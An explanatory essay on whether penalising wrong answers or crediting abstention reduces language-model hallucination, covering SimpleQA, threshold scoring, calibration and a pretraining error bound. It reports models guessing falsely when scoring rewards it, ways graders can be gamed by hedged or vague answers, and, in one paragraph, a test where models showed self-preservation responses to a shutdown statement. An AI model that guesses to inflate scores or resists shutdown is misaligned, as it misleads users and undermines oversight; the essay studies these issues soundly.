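# Can changing how language models are scored reduce hallucination, or does it only move the errors?

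## What counts as a hallucination, and how are language models scored?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next, so it can write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, and they also make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked all three "What does PGGB stand for?" in their *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

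Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, partly blame hallucinations on the tests that developers use to compare models, because most of these tests give no credit for abstaining and so favour models that guess. They propose penalising wrong answers. Whether that would make models more truthful depends partly on what counts as a hallucination, which researchers disagree about.

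### Falsehoods, errors and unfaithful summaries

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that researchers first used "hallucination" for output with no grounding in the model's input text, and later extended it to fluent but false content. Surveys now tend to keep both senses under separate names. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a factuality hallucination conflicts with knowledge about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the instructions or text in the model's input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness hallucination in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary states that the agency rejected it. The dispute over scoring is mostly about factuality hallucinations, because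 the tests at issue tend to consist of questions with no accompanying text.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, whether or not it is true. Suppose that after the 2024 Paris games, you ask a model whose training data ended in September 2023 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers "Tokyo". Bang and colleagues call this a factual mistake but not a hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned. Now suppose you give a model a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and ask where, according to the document, they took place. If it answers "Paris", they count that as a hallucination, even though the games really were in Paris. The ordinary definition would count the first answer as a hallucination but not the second.

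Bang and colleagues' definition, which compares a model's answers with its training data, has some merit because it separates a model that invents things from one that is merely out of date. But they point out that it is hard to apply, because the supporting sentence could be anywhere in an enormous training corpus. Checking answers against real-world facts is usually easier, and most experiments on scoring do that.

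Hallucinations are also only one kind of error. A misspelling or an arithmetic mistake is an error, but it need not be a plausible false claim about the world. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had to distinguish hallucinations from other errors so that human annotators could label 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions. They define hallucinations as a subset of errors in which the model presents an unsupported claim as fact.

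Hedged guesses are a problem for that rule. For example, a model might be asked who scored a certain goal and reply that it isn't sure but thinks it was van Dijk, which is wrong. Alansari and Luqman would count this as an error but not a hallucination, because the model expressed doubt. The graders of SimpleQA, a widely used test of factual knowledge, would mark it incorrect. Both choices are defensible, but a model could avoid many hallucinations under the first rule by putting "I think" in front of every guess, which would gain it nothing under the second.

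Researchers also differ on how to score a long answer with one false detail. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count any response containing one or more falsehoods as an error, though they concede that for something like a biography it would be more natural to speak of degrees. Alansari and Luqman label a response "no hallucination" if the main answer is right, and record any invented detail separately as a partial hallucination.

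### Training, testing and SimpleQA

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus whose statements aren't labeled true or false. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers they prefer. They then test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores. The usual method is binary scoring, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The average of these points is the model's accuracy.

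SimpleQA is the benchmark that comes up most often in the debate about hallucination. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote the questions. Each had to have a single indisputable answer, so a question would ask "which city" rather than "where", and the answer could not change over time. A second trainer independently answered every question, and the team dropped those on which the two disagreed. A third trainer then answered a random 1,000 of the remaining questions. After checking the mismatched answers by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because questions were ambiguous or reputable sources contradicted each other.

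A trainer could keep a question in SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Because this rule selects for hard questions, the error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks an ordinary question.

A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades, so the grader seems reliable enough. Under its instructions, if the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that the vaguer figure neither confirms nor contradicts the truth. A model can therefore avoid having a wrong number marked incorrect by stating it less precisely.

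### The same mistakes over three denominators

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and leaves 30 unanswered. Its error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, is 20%. The same 20 wrong answers amount to 29% of the 70 questions it answered, and 40% of the 50 it either got wrong or left unanswered.

Any of these could be called "the hallucination rate", but they suit different purposes. The first is for someone who wants to know how often a question will get a false answer, and the second is for someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer. The third describes whether the model makes something up or declines to answer when it fails to produce the right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's blog post about the preprint, uses the first and calls it the "rate of hallucination". On SimpleQA that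 is only an approximation, because the incorrect grade also includes hedged guesses.

The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. The table applies all three to the invented example and to four real models. The figures for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o come from Wei and colleagues, and those for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini come from a SimpleQA run in the *Nature* article. The last two columns are calculated from these figures by division.

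| Model | Right | Wrong (share of all questions) | Unanswered | Wrong as share of answers given | Wrong as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50% | 20% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% | 97% |

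Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had less than a third of GPT-4o's error rate across all questions because it declined to answer most of them. It also gave far fewer correct answers, and when it did answer, it was wrong about four times in five, compared with three in five for GPT-4o. Which model hallucinated more therefore depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of those answered. The comparison between the newer models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, is simpler. GPT-5-mini does better on all three measures of error, although o4-mini has higher accuracy and would rank first under binary scoring.

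An error rate also means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers, because a model that abstained from every question would have an error rate of zero but be useless. Haiku's coverage was about 25% and GPT-4o's was 99%.

### Calibration and discrimination

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some way to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers measure two properties of this ability that are easy to confuse. One is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she uses. Wei and colleagues asked language models to give a percentage confidence with each answer on SimpleQA and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked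 the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of implied confidence.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A confidence cut-off can't help it abstain on the questions it would get wrong, because any cut-off keeps all of its answers or rejects all of them. A model can also discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives 30% confidence to all its right answers and 20% to all its wrong ones.

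Some benchmarks report calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as a rough sign of hallucination. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Kalai and colleagues object to this use with two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If a model always answers correctly but still reports 0% confidence, it never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error.

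The second case is enough to show that calibration error cannot stand in for a count of false claims. The first depends on how one treats hedging. A reader who sees "0% confident" beside an answer has been warned, and by Alansari and Luqman's rule such an answer would not be a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that some people ignore such warnings, and that in many applications it would be better to withhold the answer. That seems right as advice about products, but it also shows that the first case is less clear-cut than it looks.

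### How a metric reaches a model

Changing a metric does not by itself change a model. Rescoring last year's answers under a new rule may reverse the models' ranking, but the false answers remain false. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A scoring rule can still affect what a model writes in three ways.

The quickest way to adapt a model to a scoring rule is to state the rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if it tells the model how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and a closed rubric if it does not. The wording can have a large effect. With closed rubrics, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA unanswered and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt made clear that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the model should always guess, the same model, without retraining, left 1.5% unanswered and got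 76.7% wrong, while its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. This instruction increased false answers, and the remedy depends on instructions also being able to reduce them.

Developers can also use the rule as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, they score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score deducts points for wrong answers (an error penalty), the adjustment may carry over to later conversations in which no prompt mentions scoring.

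The third way scoring can affect models is through developers' choices. Developers compare candidate models, data and training methods by their benchmark scores, release the versions that do well, and win praise for topping leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues rely heavily on this mechanism when they argue that accuracy-based tests make hallucination persist. It is also the hardest of the three to test, because nobody can rerun the past few years of AI development with different leaderboards. Even a well-done prompting experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if the leaderboards changed.

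Whichever way the rule takes effect, it scores only what the test contains. Wei and colleagues caution that SimpleQA covers short questions with a single verifiable answer, and leave open whether skill at those carries over to long responses full of facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks examine short and long answers separately, so a model could improve on one and not the other without anyone noticing. A short-answer test would also miss invented citations. A drop in the measured error rate could therefore mean that false claims have become rarer, or that they have moved to kinds of output the test doesn't cover.

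## How does a scoring rule reward guessing or abstaining?

Suppose someone asks a language model for a stranger's birthday and the model has no idea. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under binary scoring a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues use this example in OpenAI's blog post and point out that over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will look better than a careful one. The guessing model will also state about 364 false birthdays for every true one, but each false one scores zero, the same as "I don't know".

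In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this and call the proof trivial. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. It always is, because the list of plausible answers is finite and includes a right one. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so even a model that can search the web gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

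"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two imaginary models. Model A expresses uncertainty when it should and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B scores higher on binary tests, which give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention.

This result is about scores, so it matters for hallucination only if developers train or select models for accuracy. It is also only part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation, since they argue that pretraining produces falsehoods before any benchmark is used.

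### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards to see how common binary scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a benchmark of their own. Nine of the ten benchmarks on these leaderboards give no credit for abstaining.

| Grading method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
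|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer, which a language model judges (Humanity's Last Exam also has multiple-choice questions) | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks by a program | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rating out of 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench, which uses real user chats, may not encourage models to abstain. Under its rubric, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" could score lower than a partly made-up answer.

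Kalai and colleagues looked at only ten benchmarks, which they chose for their prominence in mid-2025. HELM's wider collection includes some tests that credit abstention, such as BBQ, a social bias test in which the correct response is often that the answer can't be known.

The nine benchmarks also differ in how closely they relate to hallucination. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, so the reward for guessing is large, but the model only has to pick a letter. On an open question like the birthday, guessing means inventing a fact, and a blind guess earns almost nothing, though a model with a hunch may gain more. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and it's unclear what abstaining would mean there. So the review is good evidence that abstaining rarely helps a model's score on prominent benchmarks, but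 weaker evidence that those benchmarks reward the invented facts people worry about.

### Penalising wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means when

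p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A model gets the highest average score by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining when it is below.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks, by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so answering is again better when p is above t. The table shows both versions for a model that has a 60% chance of being right.

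| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Gain from answering rather than abstaining, with the penalty | The same gain, if abstaining earns t points instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The model should answer in the first two rows and abstain in the other two, whichever version the grader uses. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint for 3.)

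Subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t converts a score that gives credit t for abstaining into one that penalizes wrong answers. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer goes from 0 to −3, an abstention goes from 0.75 to 0, and a correct answer stays at 1. Because the conversion is the same for every question, the two versions rank models in the same order at any given threshold t. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the abstention credit because they think its incentives are easier to understand.

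The two versions can still give different impressions. With t = 0.75, a model that never answers scores 0 under the penalty but 75% under the credit. The credit also shrinks the gaps between models, so a lead of 0.4 points with a penalty of 9 becomes 0.04 when abstaining earns 0.9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports some results on both scales for this reason. If a leaderboard averaged scores over several thresholds, the penalty version would give much more weight to strict thresholds, so the two versions could rank different models first.

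Wei and colleagues had already suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers when they introduced SimpleQA in 2024. They also reported an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of its attempted answers that are right. They warn that a model can raise its F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the threshold is usually lower. Their formula implies that an extra answer raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score, so the F-score rewards more guessing from weaker models. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, the threshold is about 4%.

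A fixed penalty closes this loophole, although Wei and colleagues concede that its size is somewhat arbitrary. With a penalty of 9, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero.

### Chow's rule and negative marking

The idea of a confidence threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated the recognition of printed characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. A machine that can't tell which character it is reading can "reject" it, which means abstaining from classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits a second paper by Chow, from 1970, with the cost-based model that researchers still use.

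*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the resulting rule in modern form. If a wrong classification costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. The threshold 1 − c equals t. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure, which is an error penalty of 4 in the terms used above.

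*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew out of this work and describes how a system can pass the cases it rejects to a human expert, which could be valuable in areas like medical diagnosis. This gives c a fairly concrete meaning, since someone can estimate what the expert's time costs. A chatbot that says "I don't know" usually has no expert to pass the question to, so c is harder to estimate.

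*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only when the estimated probabilities are accurate. Suppose a language model is 90% confident in each of a set of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, it will answer because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

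Examiners have long used similar rules on students. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE as tests that penalise wrong answers or give equivalent credit for blanks. A small penalty is enough to discourage blind guessing. On a question with five options, for example, a blind guess scores zero on average if the penalty is 1/4, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. The penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for language models are much harsher, and would discourage many educated guesses too.

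The threshold is also right only for a test-taker whose sole aim is a high average score. A risk-averse student may leave a question blank even though guessing would raise their score on average, and so do worse than a bolder classmate who knows no more. Scores under negative marking therefore depend on willingness to gamble as well as knowledge. Something similar could happen to a language model that post-training has made unusually reluctant to answer.

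### Scoring stated confidence

With a threshold of 80%, a model should answer whether it is 85% or 99% sure. The Brier score instead grades the model's confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its score is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, and lower is better.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 60%, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. A confidence of 100% gives an expected score of 0.40, and 30% gives 0.33. Reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score, and statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

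The Brier score has a close connection with error penalties. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, and for the Brier score the mixture is easy to work out. Imagine a grader who picks t at random between 0 and 1, gives t points for an abstention, and counts the model as answering whenever q is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, the model's score comes to

(1 + y − B)/2,

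where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and B is the Brier score. For a given answer, then, a better Brier score means better decisions about when to answer, averaged over every possible threshold.

However, the Brier score on its own leaves out y, so, like calibration error, it gives a perfect score to a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. Developers would have to report accuracy alongside it.

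Numerical confidence can also be awkward in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers a question about somebody's birthday with a stated confidence of 1/365. "I don't know" would serve the user better. However, a threshold discards information that some users would want, such as the difference between a 55% hunch and near certainty.

### Two models under three penalties

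The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in the *Nature* article show how much the choice of penalty can matter. With closed rubrics, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The table scores these responses with three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
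| o4-mini | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It takes very little to reverse o4-mini's lead under binary scoring. The two models draw level at a penalty of about 0.08, and GPT-5-mini is ahead at anything higher. (OpenAI's blog post has figures for a similar pair, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini. They come from a different evaluation and don't belong in the same comparison.)

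With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both score lower than a model that never answers, which would score zero. A model's penalised score is above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than t, which is 50% at this penalty. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered and o4-mini on 21%.

These scores don't show that people are better off with a chatbot that never answers. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so accuracy is unusually low. The score also treats an abstention as neutral, which it may not be for someone who needs an answer. And the models could not adapt to the penalty because nobody had told them about it.

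### Stating the rule in the question

Graders have traditionally applied penalties after the model answers, without showing it the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues want to use open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question itself. In the *Nature* experiments, the text added to the question gives the threshold t. For t = 0.75, it instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and states that abstaining earns 75% credit.

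Other researchers give the model only the points, not a confidence threshold. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instructs the model to maximise its expected reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. Under these points, the model should answer only if it is more than about 99% confident, but it has to work out that threshold itself.

One reason to use open rubrics is that they allow a fairer comparison between models. When the threshold isn't stated, whether a model's level of caution is right depends on a penalty it hasn't been given, which is why o4-mini is better at L = 0 and GPT-5-mini at L = 1. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best at every unstated threshold unless it is always correct. If the question states the threshold, a single model could be best at every threshold by answering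 more often when the penalty for errors is low and less often when it is high.

They call this behavioural calibration and suggest testing it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. Moon derives two further checks. If a model's beliefs don't change with the threshold, then its coverage should never rise as the threshold rises, and it should never answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. These checks can catch a model that isn't following the rule, but passing them doesn't show that a model is following it, because a model that answered the same 40% of questions at every threshold would also pass both.

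Open rubrics also make it less important to choose the right penalty. Developers might never agree on how large a hidden penalty should be, and those whose models did badly could reasonably complain that the test was unfair. If the penalty is stated in the question, Kalai and colleagues think even an arbitrary or random one would work.

They also argue that open rubrics would stop accuracy tests from penalizing cautious models. With a prompt to always guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% of answers correct against 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had apparently been behind only because it abstained so often. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed because it had already been answering almost every question.

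GPT-5-mini's extra guesses raised its correct answers by 5.8 percentage points, enough to put it first on accuracy, but they also raised its wrong answers by 55.9 points. If its earlier answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the new guesses were right, so a penalty of just over 0.1 per wrong answer would have made those guesses lower its score.

Kalai and colleagues accept these extra false statements because the model is guessing on request, as a student might in an exam but not in everyday life. They hope to avoid a model that treats every conversation as an exam. In their experiment with four frontier models, most abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

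Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine, for example, don't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess when unsure if no penalty was stated. Closed rubrics, which don't tell the model the penalties, are closer to ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a closed-rubric test with penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, but they think such penalties would be hard to set.

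### Choosing the threshold and grading the answers

Someone still has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any penalty above zero. In a talk about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said the score for a wrong answer could be "as negative as you want", depending on the target threshold.

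The harm from an error also varies a lot between questions, and even between wrong answers to the same question. The *Nature* article contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Overestimating the elevator's limit is worse than underestimating it. Ideally the penalty would reflect these harms, but the preprint calls that impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. A single penalty for a whole benchmark is a compromise, and the model that scores best under it may not be the best choice for a particular use.

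Hedged answers are another difficulty. SimpleQA's grader makes no allowance for hedging, so if errors are penalized, a hedged error loses as many points as a confident one. A model that is unsure of its answer must either give it and risk the full penalty or withhold it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but defend them because they at least allow a model to abstain.

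The difference between an error and an abstention can also be small. On a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children, the grader marks "Malia" as incorrect because it omits Sasha. An answer that he has two children, one named Malia, but that expresses uncertainty about the other's name is marked as not attempted. With t = 0.9, the first answer would earn nothing and the second 0.9 points. That seems fair, since the second answer makes clear that it is incomplete. But the grader also counts vague figures as not attempted, so abstention credit could reward a model for statements too vague to be wrong.

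A model's measured abstention rate can depend on the grading method. Moon tested small open models with the wording from the *Nature* article. Nearly two in five of the replies that the main grader, a language model, counted as abstentions had no statement of abstention in the first sentence. For one model, this grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simpler rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence found only 1%. If each abstention earned 0.75 points, the choice between these methods could change the model's score by up to about 14 points out of 100.

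Grading mistakes can also weaken the penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. If a grader passes 10% of wrong answers, a 50% confidence threshold effectively falls to 44%, because some wrong guesses earn credit. With a penalty of 0.1, even an answer certain to be false would score slightly higher on average than abstaining.

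Marking correct answers wrong matters most when the penalty is large. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA questions are faulty. If a model knew every true answer but disagreed with the answer key on 3% of questions, it would average 0.7 points per question with a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 100, as in the prompt from *Honesty over Accuracy*, it would lose about 2 points per question and would score higher by never answering.

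## Does rewarding abstention treat the cause of hallucination or only a symptom?

Even with perfect grading, a scoring rule can only change which answers a model gives. It can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. Some researchers therefore object that rewarding abstention treats a symptom of hallucination and leaves the cause in place. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, direct this objection at the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. Their argument has roughly four steps:

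1. Falsehoods originate in the way language models learn.
2. A new scoring rule adds no knowledge and leaves the model's architecture alone.
3. A model has no access to whether a claim is grounded in fact, so its "I don't know" is one more learned pattern of words.
4. Rewarding abstention therefore hides the fault without repairing it.

Kalai and colleagues accept the first step and have proved a version of it. The second step is mostly right, although training a model under a new rule changes its weights. The dispute is over the third step and whether the fourth follows.

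### Why transformers might be bound to invent things

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that generate each word or piece of a word from the text before it. In their earlier *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) call transformers "coherence engines". Training rewards them for text that resembles human writing, whether or not it is true. The most likely continuation is usually true when the subject is well covered in the training data. On obscure subjects, the model still writes fluently and fills the gaps with plausible details, which is how Ackermann and Emanuilov explain invented biographies and citations.

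Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of asking a model how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. The model may write a fluent account, although Galileo lived some nineteen centuries after Aristotle. The same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked for them directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to checks that developers have added on top, which they think mask the problem.

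They also argue that a transformer can't decline to answer, because all it can do is produce another token. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and Claude 3 Haiku left three quarters of SimpleQA unanswered. Ackermann and Emanuilov respond that a model abstains when a question resembles the ones that came with abstentions in training, and keeps making things up everywhere else. So the objection depends on the third step, that the model has no internal signal for when to stop, rather than on the need to keep producing tokens.

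### The experiments behind the objection

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* contains seven examples from GPT-4 and a test of twelve models. In one example, GPT-4 credits Marie Curie with discovering nuclear fission in 1950. Several others are odd continuations of a story, not false claims about the world. In one of these, a man without an umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain. For the test, Ackermann and Emanuilov gave each model a statement about shutdown and scored the replies for signs of self-preservation, such as protest or negotiation. Ten models showed more of these signs when the statement followed a fictional history of reasoning. The test didn't measure factual errors, so it has little bearing on whether changing how models are scored can reduce them.

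*Incentives or Ontology?* reports no new experiment. Its evidence comes from another paper by the same pair, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025). They wrote 17,726 questions and answers about American rivers and compared several ways of getting models to answer them. In one, they fine-tuned (trained further) Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, on data in which "I don't know" replaced incorrect answers. Only 56.7% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, meaning that the pair's database of river facts didn't support an answer. They call this barely better than chance and conclude that models learn to say "I don't know" without learning where their knowledge ends.

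This is weak evidence against new scoring rules. The model imitated examples of "I don't know", and no condition rewarded abstaining or penalised wrong answers. The comparison with chance is also doubtful. If a model abstained at random, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate would match the share of questions that called for abstaining, which need not be 50%. The fine-tuning also seems to have gone badly. A second copy of Gemma, which Ackermann and Emanuilov trained on the entire dataset to recall the answers, got 8.5% right, compared with 16.7% for the original. Each figure comes from a single run.

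Their own remedy, the licensing oracle, is a program that checks each claim against the database. The system outputs "I don't know" if the database lacks the claim or if the claim breaks a rule, such as that rivers flow downhill. They report that every abstention was appropriate and that the system gave no false answers. But an abstention counts as appropriate when the database doesn't support the claim, and the oracle abstains whenever the database lacks the claim, so the design guaranteed a near-perfect score. A language model had also filled in about 15% of the database's attributes, so a claim could match the database and still be false.

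The oracle is a sensible design for subjects where a good database exists, but it fits poorly with the fourth step of the objection, because it prevents false answers by abstaining and leaves the transformer unchanged. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this, writing that the oracle "compensates for what the model cannot do". So their objection must be to letting the model decide when to abstain, which is the third step again, rather than to abstention itself.

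### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

The first step has much better support, and the proof comes from the people who propose the new scoring. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training data is true. They do this by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and recognising it. Writing is in a sense the harder of the two, because a model that writes only valid text must implicitly be rejecting all the invalid alternatives. If a model would do badly at recognising valid text, it will therefore also write some invalid text. The theorem is

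err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

and its terms have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. For hallucinations, that means a plausible text with at least one falsehood in it.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate on a test that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The language model acts as the classifier. It counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
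- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. For birthdays this is tiny, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model rates above the cut-off. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose someone's birthday is missing from the training data and the model gives each of 365 dates an equal chance. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

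The theorem is informative only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. Calibration in this sense concerns how closely the model's text matches the frequencies in its training data, not how accurately the model reports its confidence to a user.

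Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a good model can recognise valid examples and makes few errors. It can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so it must have seen that birthday in training. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler lower bound on a calibrated pretrained model's error rate, which is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of them.

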